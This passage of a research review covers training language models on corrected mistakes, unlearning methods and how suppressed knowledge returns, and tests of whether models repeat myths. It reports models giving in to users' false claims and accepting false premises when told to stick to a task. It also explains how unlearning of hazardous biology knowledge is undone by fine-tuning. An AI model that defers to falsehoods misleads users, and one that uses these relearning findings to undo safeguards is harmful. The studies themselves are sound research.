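### More mistakes in training, fewer in the answers

Ye and colleagues trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch. Before each step of a solution, they inserted a mistake with a fixed probability, and after each inserted mistake, they added another with the same probability. At a rate of 50%, the solutions contained about one mistake for every correct step.

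All the models trained on the same number of tokens. Mistakes make solutions longer, so the models with more mistakes in their data saw fewer problems, which should have put them at a disadvantage. The models trained on flawless solutions are unexposed controls, which many of the studies of false claims lack.

Most of the tests used problems that needed more operations than any in training, and an answer counted as correct only if every step was right. The table shows the average over all the tests and the result on one of the hardest, which had 23 operations per problem, compared with at most 15 in training.

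| Rate of mistakes | Average, trained on all words | Average, mistakes masked | Hard test, trained on all words | Hard test, mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | – | 78.3% | – |
| 5% | 93.3% | 93.1% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 94.5% | 93.2% |

At the highest rate, the average share of failed problems fell from 8.2% to 2.5%. Masking the mistakes barely changed the averages, though it helped by two to four points on the hard test at the lower rates, but not at 50%. Each figure is the best of two training runs and two ways of generating answers, so differences of a point or two mean little.

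The models trained at a rate of 20% without masking also made few false starts, retracting fewer than 0.3 steps per correctly solved problem, even on the long problems. At 50%, they retracted two to four steps per problem, and masking reduced that number. So heavy exposure did make the models write more mistakes, but they retracted them and got more answers right. In the terms used here for false claims, the retracted mistakes were mentioned rather than asserted.

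The models seemed to need practice at correcting mistakes, not just a way to notice them. In models trained on flawless solutions, the internal activity already contained much of the information needed to notice mistakes. A classifier reading it could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated. But when the researchers used such a classifier to make the model redo doubtful steps, accuracy on one hard test rose only from 78% to 80%. Training on retracted mistakes raised it to about 95%.

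The retractions had to be accurate if there were many of them. In a simpler version, the researchers inserted a later step from the same solution and retracted it, whether or not it was a mistake at that point. This worked well at a rate of 10%, where the average was 95.5%. At 50%, the average fell to 74.6%, far below the average for models trained on flawless solutions. Masking the inserted steps didn't help (73.1%), probably because the models still learned to write the unjustified retractions. A developer whose collection of "myths" included many true statements might have the same problem.

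### Adding the mistakes after pretraining

These gains came from models trained on mistakes and their corrections throughout pretraining. A developer who wants to vaccinate a model usually starts with one that someone else pretrained, and often fine-tunes it with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Ye and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune models pretrained on error-free solutions, using data with a 20% rate of mistakes.

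| Training | Average, trained on all words | Average, mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless pretraining only | 91.8% | – |
| Then LoRA with the fewest added parameters | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| Then LoRA, best average at any size | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Then fine-tuning of all parameters | 96.9% | 96.9% |

LoRA brought no significant improvement at any size. With the smallest version, accuracy on the hard test from the earlier table fell from 78.3% to 59.4%, or to 73.0% with masking, which had made little difference in pretraining. Fine-tuning all the parameters worked, but it used as much data as the original pretraining.

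Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should put mistakes and corrections into the pretraining data. However, in *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) found that they also helped with much less training, applied to an existing model, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenCoder. The researchers trained it to turn questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. GPT-4o wrote out the reasoning steps for 9,135 training examples. The researchers then inserted steps from later in the reasoning as mistakes, followed each with a retraction and the right step, and trained all the model's parameters.

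The model trained on flawless reasoning got the right query result for 54.7% of test questions. Models trained with mistakes inserted scored higher at all five rates tested, with a low of 56.5% at a 10% mistake rate and a high of 58.7% at 20%. On the questions classed as challenging, a 30% rate raised the score from 39.5% to 43.3%, but three of the five rates lowered it. The published margins of error come from repeatedly sampling each trained model's answers, not from repeating the training, so some of these differences could be chance.

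LoRA failed here too, scoring between 11.7% and 50.1% depending on its size. But Raczkowska and colleagues compared it with full training on flawless reasoning and did not train a LoRA model on flawless reasoning, so LoRA may have been a poor way to learn this task, with or without mistakes. Together, the two studies suggest that the number of trainable parameters may matter more than whether the training counts as pretraining.

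### Tests on general-purpose models

Later experiments with general-purpose and reasoning models have had mixed results. Three of them masked the mistakes, so they tested whether a model can learn to recover from errors but didn't test the safety of training it to write them.

In *S3C-MATH*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several models on 395,000 ordinary solutions and 532,000 that each contained a wrong step, an explanation of the error and a correction. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama 3 8B scored 33.1%, compared with 30.6% when trained on the ordinary solutions alone, and Llama 3 70B scored 46.2%, compared with 45.7%. The models trained on mistakes also had more data, which could explain these gains without any benefit from the mistakes.

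A better-controlled test was less encouraging. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They inserted errors into a fifth of the solutions, followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. Compared with training on clean solutions, this raised accuracy by less than five points on multiplication and by about ten points on Sudoku for two of the three models.

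The models learned to correct planted errors much better than the errors that models naturally make. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 detected 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, it detected 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of the failures it repeated the original error. This happened even though the planted errors included over 95% of a sample of the models' natural multiplication errors. Because a model can write that it has made a mistake and then repeat it, corrections that rely on the model recognizing a falsehood may fail.

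Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, instead used the models' own failed attempts. They cut each attempt off partway through, had the model continue until it reached the right answer, and trained it on the successful continuations. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 30.0% to 37.5%, compared with 34.7% after training on the same number of fully correct solutions. The method beat correct-only training on all seven tests for both this model and a larger one, usually by one to three points.

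Preference-based training has also had modest success. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports average gains of 0.5 to 5.4 points for seven models trained to prefer correcting a wrong step over continuing from it. But in a small pilot with two Qwen3 models, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found that training on verified corrections made the models better at predicting corrections but not reliably better at recovering from errors.

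### Many different mistakes or one repeated claim

None of these experiments repeated a particular false claim. This matters because, as Ye and colleagues point out, a model can still learn to favor correct steps when half of the attempted steps are mistakes, if there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. Suppose the training data contain 160 steps, half of them mistakes, and each step has two correct options and eight wrong ones. Each correct option then appears 40 times on average, and each wrong one 10 times.

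Suppose 160 training texts begin with "Lake Baikal is in". Half are plain true statements, and half are labeled falsehoods that state the myth first.

| Training text | Correct continuations | Wrong continuations | Most common continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 options, 40 times each | 8 options, 10 times each | A correct step |
| Lake Baikal | "Russia", 80 times | "Mongolia", 80 times | A tie |

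Both rows contain equal numbers of right and wrong continuations. If a model reproduced these frequencies and the software drew from them at random, the model would be wrong half the time in both cases. If the software always picked the most likely continuation, the model would always take a correct step in mathematics, but its answer about the lake could be either right or wrong. Without the 80 plain true statements, every text would begin with the myth, and "Russia" would appear only after the rejection.

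The real mathematics data were even more favorable than this example. The program generated new problems throughout training, so the models would rarely have trained on the same mistake in the same problem twice. A myth, by contrast, is the same claim each time, so a model can memorize it.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how the variety of errors affects a model when the errors are neither labeled nor corrected. He trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, solved 52.8% of test problems. When the errors for each type of problem all followed a single false rule, a model of the same size solved 35.5%.

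Another of his experiments shows how much of this advantage can come from splitting up the wrong answers. With one false rule, a very small model ranked the correct solution above a wrong one in 47% of comparisons. With two false rules this rose to 79%, and with ten to 90%. The correct solutions' share of the total probability didn't rise, however. They ranked higher because each wrong answer now had a smaller share, not because the models had become better at telling right from wrong. Random errors did give the 86-million-parameter model a modest real preference for the truth. It gave correct solutions 59% of the probability, while copying the frequencies would have given them 50%.

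Repeating a consistent error strongly increased the model's preference for it. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. A label might weaken this effect, but these experiments can't show by how much.

In mathematics, a model can also work out why a step was wrong. In the problem about bags, the number of daypacks depends on quantities that the solution hasn't yet calculated. A quantity can't be calculated before the numbers it depends on, and this rule explains every accurate retraction in the data and also applies to new problems. No such rule shows that Lake Baikal isn't in Mongolia, so the model has to memorize that fact.

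The mathematics data also corrects each mistake immediately after it appears. A model that starts with a mistake can still correct it and reach the right solution, which counts as a success on the tests. But a model asked to name Lake Baikal's country in one word has no room to correct a wrong answer.

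## What unlearning shows about suppressed knowledge

Suppose the corrections work, and a model that used to place Lake Baikal in Mongolia now answers "Russia". Training may have removed the false claim, or the model may still contain it but no longer state it. The answer is the same either way, but a suppressed claim could return when a user words a question oddly or when someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose.

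Research on *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, can help tell these cases apart. Researchers usually try to remove private data, copyrighted books and hazardous science rather than myths. Early methods mostly suppressed knowledge without removing it, though some methods from 2026 are much better at removing it.

### Three ways to make a model forget

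The most obvious method is to run training in reverse, so that it raises the loss on the unwanted text instead of lowering it. Developers usually combine this with ordinary training on text they want the model to keep:

L = −L_forget + λ · L_retain

L_forget is the loss on the unwanted text, L_retain is the loss on the rest, and λ sets the weight of L_retain. Ordinary fine-tuning has no penalty for repeating myths, and L_forget works like one.

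Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels and found that raising its loss on the text was unpromising. If the text contains "Hello. My name is Harry", raising the loss on "Harry" mostly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". The method is also slow where the model is most certain, because the training signal against a word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. And after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", lowering the probability of "Ron" only raises that of "Hermione". Penalizing "Mongolia" could similarly raise the probability of "Kazakhstan" instead of "Russia".

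A second method trains the model on substitute answers, so that it learns what to write instead. Eldan and Russinovich chose this one.

The third method disrupts the model's internal activity. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version, *representation misdirection* (RMU). Training pushes the activity in certain layers toward a random direction when the model reads unwanted text, and keeps it close to what it was before on other text.

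### Forgetting Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to know what a model that had never read the novels would write at each point in them. They got GPT-4 to list about 1,500 names and expressions from the books with neutral replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They put the replacements into the text and recorded which words Llama-2-7B then expected next. They also trained a copy of the model further on the books, to see which words it came to favor. For each possible next word, they combined the two scores:

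target score = neutral score − 5 · max(0, book score − neutral score)

As an example with invented scores, consider the word after "Harry Potter studies". If "magic" scores 4 after the neutral text and 6 in the copy trained on the books, its target score is 4 − 10 = −6. If "art" scores 3 in both, its target score stays at 3 and it becomes the substitute answer. Eldan and Russinovich then fine-tuned the original model to write the substitutes after the original text, which took about one hour of processor time, compared with 184,000 hours for pretraining.

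Eldan and Russinovich measured the model's familiarity with the Harry Potter books by giving it 300 prompts and scoring how much its continuations revealed about them. After unlearning, the score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on general benchmarks fell only slightly. The unlearned model wrote that Harry Potter's best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon" and called Harry Potter a British actor, writer and director, so unlearning had replaced true answers with false ones. The model still revealed a few details, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich warned that their tests might miss knowledge that other methods could draw out, and they published the model so that others could try.

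Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the unlearned model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They measured a familiarity score 77% lower than the original model's, compared with 98% lower in the first paper. The score stayed lower than the original model's when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. It rose somewhat when the prompt included a summary of the books or their opening lines.

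On trivia questions, however, the unlearned model did nearly as well as the original when choosing between two answers, and slightly better when writing short ones. On easy questions, a classifier reading the model's internal activity found the right answer as often as it did with the original. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score favored the method, because a high score requires the names and terms that the model had been trained to avoid. A developer who trained a model never to write "Mongolia" near "Baikal", and then tested it only by having it continue sentences, could similarly mistake avoidance of the word for a change in what the model knows.

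Fine-tuning the unlearned model on about a tenth of the books' text brought its familiarity score close to the original model's. The excerpts could have taught the model about the books again, which weakens the evidence that unlearning had only suppressed its knowledge.

### Facts that return after training on other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, divided a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, into two groups. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn both groups, retrained it on the first, and tested it on the second. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the model can recall the second group after this retraining, it must have kept those facts.

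The unlearning methods tested were gradient ascent with retained text, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The last method trains a model that knows the truth on false statements that aren't labeled as false, which is almost the reverse of correcting a myth.

Deeb and Roger gave the unlearned and original models the same retraining, then measured recovery by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the second group by the original model's. For facts from pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had left the model's other knowledge mostly intact. If the original model reached 70%, for example, the unlearned one reached at least 62%. These results suggest that most of the information had stayed in the model. Even training on plain false statements hadn't removed it, although that training used several different wrong answers to each question rather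 than repeating one.

The results were different for facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people and then made it unlearn them. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but the recovery rate with the other two methods was below 35%. Guessing among four answers gives 25%, and a model that had never learned these birth years reached at most 31% after the same retraining, so those two methods seem to have left very little of the knowledge.

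Fine-tuning may make superficial changes that are easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that in models that process both images and text, fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much faster under unlearning than pretrained knowledge.

But unlearning can also hide fine-tuned facts without removing them. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers and then allowed unlearning to change only the second half. Accuracy on the unwanted birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The setup was artificial, designed to leave the knowledge in place, and the main comparison used only one set of fine-tuned facts. Even so, it would be risky to assume that a developer can always remove a fine-tuned claim.

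A false claim may be especially hard to remove if the model learned it alongside its correction. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on the same facts in differently arranged texts. A fact was much harder to unlearn if it shared a passage with material that the model was supposed to keep. An example of such a passage is "Lake Baikal is in Mongolia. That is false: Lake Baikal is in Russia." A developer removing the myth would want the model to lose the first claim but keep the fact that the lake is in Russia. The same experiments suggest that teaching a fact in several paraphrases makes it easier to unlearn later.

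### Models that never saw the material

A model that has lost some knowledge should behave like one that never had it. Lee and colleagues tested whether matching such a model's outputs is enough to show that the knowledge is gone. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another only on English. They then trained the first to imitate the second on both languages until their outputs nearly matched. When they then trained both on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the English-only model. A fresh model trained to imitate the English-only one had no such head start. Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs even though one retains something the other never learned.

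O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents with no visible loss of general ability. They compared the filtered models with models trained on the unfiltered data and then put through *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted material.

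At first, the two approaches did about equally well. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The suppressed knowledge quickly came back, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. When they instead trained the models on the hazardous topic itself, the filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards applied after pretraining.

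In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing information explains the slow relearning, because rewriting a model's parameters in an equivalent form could erase or reverse the filtered model's advantage over an unfiltered one. Their objection concerns deliberate retraining on the topic and doesn't account for the Wikipedia result, which is closer to what happens to a model in ordinary use.

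O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed them into the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' scores for correct answers. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better on multiple-choice questions. They also think the documents failed to implant a coherent false belief because each was corrupted separately, with no consistent set of false claims. Slocum and colleagues did implant such beliefs, using documents that agreed with one another about each claim.

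*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to keep knowledge separate without filtering. Training steers what a model learns from biology articles into a designated set of parameters, which the developer can then remove. On Wikipedia text, this removed biology knowledge with less loss of other knowledge than filtering did. With labeled falsehoods, removing the parameters that hold a myth would probably also remove the model's knowledge that the myth is false.

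### Stronger unlearning in 2026

The best result on Deeb and Roger's test comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They began by asking why suppressed knowledge returns so easily. A model's internal activity varies mostly along a few main directions, which many texts share. They found that ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activity along these directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses along one direction:

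share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

Here σ² is the activity's normal variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. If c · σ² · T is 3 for a main direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining reverses only 3%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore steered unlearning away from the main directions. They built on *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), which introduced a way to remove what many texts have in common, so that training acts on what is specific to the unwanted fact. The table shows accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining.

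| Facts and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, basic method | 68.4% | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| Years, with CIR | 68.4% | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| Years, with CIR and the new method | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Hazardous biology, basic method | 64.0% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| Hazardous biology, with CIR | 64.0% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| Hazardous biology, with CIR and the new method | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

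The combined method leaves both scores near the 25% expected from guessing, and the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, barely falls. For biology, most of the improvement comes from the older CIR technique. The outcome also depends on the settings, since the final biology score was 36.7% when fewer main directions were removed.

In 2024 it was reasonable to think that unlearning could only hide what a model had learned in pretraining. This result weakens that view, because these facts did not resurface under the test that had exposed the older methods. It still doesn't prove that the facts were removed. Deeb and Roger point out that a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass their test. Xiao and colleagues also focused on retraining and did not try to draw out the knowledge through prompts, which they leave to later work.

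Suppression during pretraining has improved as well. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million with RMU applied after pretraining. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the model had trained on, so someone could still teach any of these models medicine with little additional training.

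Other recent methods still suppress knowledge rather than remove it. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) acknowledges that its forgetting is fragile. After the model was fine-tuned on just 400 ordinary instructions and replies, about 40% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that unlearning hardly changed the activity in the first two thirds of a model's layers and mainly altered the layers closest to the output.

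Training on labeled falsehoods is much more like these methods than like the strongest ones. It is ordinary fine-tuning and does nothing to steer its changes toward parts of the model where they would last. If it makes a model stop repeating a myth it already knew, it is safest to assume that the myth is still stored in the model.

### When suppression fails

A myth that comes back isn't necessarily more common than it would have been without the training. Suppose an unexposed control places Lake Baikal in Mongolia 20% of the time, and a model trained on corrections does so 3% of the time. Both models then undergo the same fine-tuning on other data. The control stays at 20%, and the corrected model rises to 18%. Almost all the benefit is gone, but the exposure effect is still −2 percentage points. Losing the suppression only moves the model back toward its starting point. To go above 20%,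 it must also have learned the claim from the labeled texts.

Unlearning experiments show that a model can retain something it no longer says. They can't show whether training a model on labeled falsehoods makes it assert more of them, because they start with a model that has already learned the material as true, whereas a model may learn a labeled falsehood together with its label.

Unlearning also has a different goal. It aims to leave no trace of the material, whereas a model that corrects users has to recognize the myth. It isn't a fault if a classifier detects the myth in such a model's internal activity, because the developer only wants the model to stop asserting it.

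O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from *propensities*, which are tendencies such as toxicity or going along with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for propensities, which don't depend on precise knowledge. This could explain why Maini and colleagues' filtered model complied with more harmful requests. Asserting a myth involves both knowledge and propensity, because the model must have learned the particular claim and be inclined to state it as true.

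Most recovery tests also involve deliberate retraining on related material, which ordinary users never do. Two findings are closer to everyday use. One is the Wikipedia result, since companies often fine-tune models on unrelated text. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports the other, that unrelated filler text before a question can bring unlearned answers back. If corrections are as shallow as unlearning, a long, rambling prompt could revive a myth that a short question doesn't.

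### Familiar myths and new claims

The risk of including a false claim in the fine-tuning data depends on whether the model already knows the claim. A common myth probably appears many times in the pretraining data, along with the truth. The model will still know the myth if a developer leaves it out of the fine-tuning data, and filtering it out of the pretraining data would mean pretraining again. One more labeled mention adds little to what the model has already learned. The unexposed control also repeats the myth some of the time, so corrections can lower the error rate. If the corrections later fail, the rate will most likely return to roughly its old level, although many repetitions in a form that trains the model to write the myth could still push it higher.

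If a claim is new to the model, such as a rumor invented last week, the control almost never asserts it unless it is easy to guess, so the labels can't lower the assertion rate much. They can only make the model more likely to reject the claim when a user brings it up, and the model learns an unnecessary falsehood in the process. The model also has no earlier tendency to assert the claim that could return, so if it later asserts the claim more often than the control does, it learned to do so from the labeled texts.

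Plausible new claims call for the most caution. Slocum and colleagues' disclaimers did little to stop models from learning such claims, though the models saw each claim thousands of times. The birthday experiment is somewhat reassuring because facts learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove than facts from pretraining with two of the three methods.

Developers can also handle new claims without training the model on them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered questions about the missing subject well. That was a weakness for the researchers' purposes, but a developer worried about rumors could use it. The developer can leave a rumor out of the training data and have the software add a fact-check to the prompt when a user asks about it. This depends on the software finding a good fact-check, because Slocum and colleagues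 found that models also follow false search results.

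## Testing with paraphrases, distraction and pressure

None of the experiments described so far compares labeled falsehoods with all of a developer's alternatives and then questions the models in difficult ways. A single experiment could do both, and it would need several hundred claims but no new techniques.

### Four versions of the training text

The experimenters would collect false claims that are harmless and easy to check, and assign each one at random to one of four conditions.

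| Condition | Training text |
|---|---|
| No exposure | An unrelated text of the same length |
| True answer alone | "Lake Baikal is in Russia." |
| Claim with correction | "Lake Baikal is in Mongolia. That is false: Lake Baikal is in Russia." |
| Claim unlabeled | "Lake Baikal is in Mongolia." |

Suppose the trained models later place the lake in Mongolia in 5%, 2%, 4% and 40% of their answers, in the order of the table. The exposure effect is the third figure minus the first, or −1 percentage point, so the corrected claim slightly lowered the error rate. But the true answer alone lowered it further, to 2%, so a developer would have done better to leave out the myth. A comparison with the unexposed control alone would have missed this. The last two figures differ by 36 points, so the correction prevented most of the harm of the bare claim.

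The unlabeled condition also shows whether the training was strong enough to teach anything. If the plain false statements had left the rate at 5%, an exposure effect of zero for the corrected ones would be very little evidence that the corrections worked.

Ideally, each claim would be tested in all four conditions. This takes four models, with the claims rotated so that a claim absent from one model's training data appears with its correction in the second model's, unlabeled in the third's, and so on. Each claim then serves as its own control. This comparison would miss effects that spread to the whole model, such as a habit of answering "that is false", because they would cancel out. Detecting them would take two more models, one trained with every claim corrected and the other with no false claims.

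Training is partly random, so the experimenters should repeat it. *TRAP* explains that comparing one model trained with a text to one trained without it gives an estimate of the text's effect that is right on average but noisy. Matching the runs reduces the noise a lot. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes an experiment on the effect of a single pretraining example, in which the compared runs shared a random seed and saw the rest of the data in the same order. Fabricated and genuine passages had very slightly different effects on the loss, but the difference went the same way for all eight seeds.

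The claims need to be comparable too. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a similar comparison using OLMo 2, an open model. The control was the developer's released training run, and the researchers trained a twin on the same data except for some replaced documents. They paired documents that were similar in length and, beforehand, about equally hard for the model to predict. For false claims, the equivalent is to measure how plausible the model rates each one before training, since this predicted which claims Slocum and colleagues' models treated as true afterward.

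### New claims and known myths

The results for new claims and familiar myths should stay separate, because a correction can substantially lower the assertion rate only if the model already repeats the claim.

The two kinds of claim also differ in how easily a model accepts them. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models made-up news reports and asked whether the reported claims were true. After seeing three copies of one report, phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted 90% of lies about invented people but only 24% of false versions of known facts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 76% and 16%. These reports were in the prompt, so the numbers don't carry over to fine-tuning. But if fine-tuning produced a similar gap, an average over both kinds of claim would mean very little, because it would depend mostly on how many of each the experimenters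 had picked.

With new claims, experimenters can choose the true answer at random. If they invent a village, they can toss a coin to decide whether its town hall is green or blue, so the false answer is no more plausible on average than the true one.

### Three kinds of difficult question

The baseline is a plain question, such as "Which country is Lake Baikal in?" The other prompts make it harder for the model to produce the answer it was trained on.

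| Test | Sample prompts |
|---|---|
| Rewording | "Whose currency should I bring to Lake Baikal?" |
| | "Complete the sentence: The world's deepest lake, Lake Baikal, is in" |
| Distraction | "Summarize this 900-word article about bread in two sentences. Then tell me which country Lake Baikal is in." |
| | "Write a 50-word caption for my photo of Lake Baikal. Include the country, and add no comments." |
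| Pressure | "No, my teacher says it's in Mongolia. Please check again." (after a correct answer) |
| | "Write a one-sided brochure about why Mongolia has the world's best lakes. Name five." |

Rewordings test whether the correction works outside the phrasing of the training text. Some should resemble that text, such as a request for common mistakes about lakes, because these prompts are most likely to bring out a habit of writing the myth. The currency question is included because Tian and Rizoiu found that a model can state a fact correctly and still make decisions that contradict it. Most rewordings should leave out the word "Mongolia", since a model might otherwise copy it from the prompt.

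Distraction tests place the question among other tasks. Pressure tests give the model a reason to prefer the false answer. Slocum and colleagues' debates did the reverse, with a second model arguing for the truth. How strong the pressure is depends partly on the source the user cites. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of seven models in five languages, found that models objected less to a false statement attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend.

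A model that gives in to every user will also give in to one who insists that Lake Baikal is in Mongolia. To account for this, the experimenters can have other users insist that the lake is in Kazakhstan, a claim the training texts never mentioned. If the exposed model gives in more often than the control model about Mongolia but not about Kazakhstan, the labeled falsehood is the likely cause.

### When the user asks for something false

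If a user asks for a story set in a world where Lake Baikal is in Mongolia, the story doesn't count as an assertion, because the model is following the request. The same applies to an essay arguing for the false location if the user explicitly asked for one.

The brochure request in the table is different because a model can write a one-sided text about Mongolia's lakes truthfully, by leaving out other countries. If the model includes Lake Baikal among the five, it has added the false claim on its own, and the answer counts. One-sided requests are therefore useful for finding false claims that direct questions don't reveal.

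Experimenters can still learn from requested fiction if they follow it with a plain question. If the model then answers "Mongolia", it is making an assertion. The unexposed control needs the same story and follow-up question, because what a model has just written might influence any model's answer.

### Telling a model not to mention something

Most research on distraction has studied instructions in the prompt rather than claims learned in fine-tuning. Two of the studies are named after a psychological experiment in which people tried not to think of a white bear and found it hard.

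*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 5,000 prompts made from a template. A prompt might introduce farm animals, tell the model not to mention sheep, and continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The researchers then measured how likely the next word was to be "sheep". The forbidden word's probability rebounded most when the added text was about the same topic, such as cows and pigs, and least when it repeated what was already in the prompt. One of the largest models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed almost no rebound.

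The detailed results suggest that longer distractors weaken the rebound, contrary to the abstract's claim that they strengthen it. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distractor type, the rebound fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the distractors. Mann and colleagues also measured the rebound against the word's probability after the longest distractors, rather than after a prompt that never named the word. Some of the rebound may therefore occur simply because a word is more likely to appear soon after someone has used it.

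In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", sometimes adding an instruction to include or avoid white bears. Across 17 concepts, the model named the concept in 48.3% of its texts when told to include it, in 10.0% when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when told to avoid it.

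The model still represented the concept internally. A classifier reading the model's internal activity generally detected the concept most strongly when the prompt asked for it, less strongly when the prompt forbade it, and much less when the prompt left it out. This held even when the instruction described the concept without naming it. The texts that avoided a concept were also closer to it in meaning than texts written without any instruction, but only slightly. So the model did not become preoccupied with the forbidden concept in the way the human experiment might suggest.

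The two studies don't really conflict, because a word can become more probable and still be too improbable to appear. Neither tests a false claim, and avoiding a word is a different task from giving the right answer. But they suggest varying a distractor's topic and length separately. An article about the Mongolian steppe before the question might have more effect than a much longer one about bread. The steppe article might also make any model more likely to write "Mongolia", even one that never trained on the myth.

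### Ordinary work as a distraction

Everyday requests distract models more than this. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 requests that each contained a false premise. One asked for the features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, although the car reached customers in 2012. The models corrected 80 to 99% of the premises when the request stood alone. The researchers then added details of the user's work, a format for the answer and an instruction to stick to the task.

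In the headline result, this suppressed between 19% and 90% of the corrections, depending on the model. But a correction counted as suppressed if the model accepted the premise in any one of up to ten versions of the request. A separate experiment with one version per condition better indicates how often a user would see the failure.

| Model | Accepted the premise: request alone | Accepted the premise: one work request | Correction suppressed at least once in up to ten |
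|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.7% | 30.0% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 58.3% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.3% | 60.0% | 84.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.0% | 50.0% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 31.0% |

(The last column covers only premises that the model had corrected when the request stood alone.)

The effect is large for four of the five models even in the middle column. A background alone, such as a thesis or a presentation, made almost no difference. A word limit raised acceptance by about 9 points on average, and an instruction against extra comments raised it by about 10. Lack of space doesn't fully explain the word limit's effect, because in another experiment Gemini accepted 39.5% of the premises with a limit of 3,000 words and 14.7% with no limit. Gemini may treat a stated length as a sign that the user wants only a finished text.

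The highest rates, up to 97%, came from prompts with instructions to state the premise as fact without caveats. Those prompts are close to requests for a false text, so the results are weaker evidence about whether a model would mislead a user who wanted the truth.

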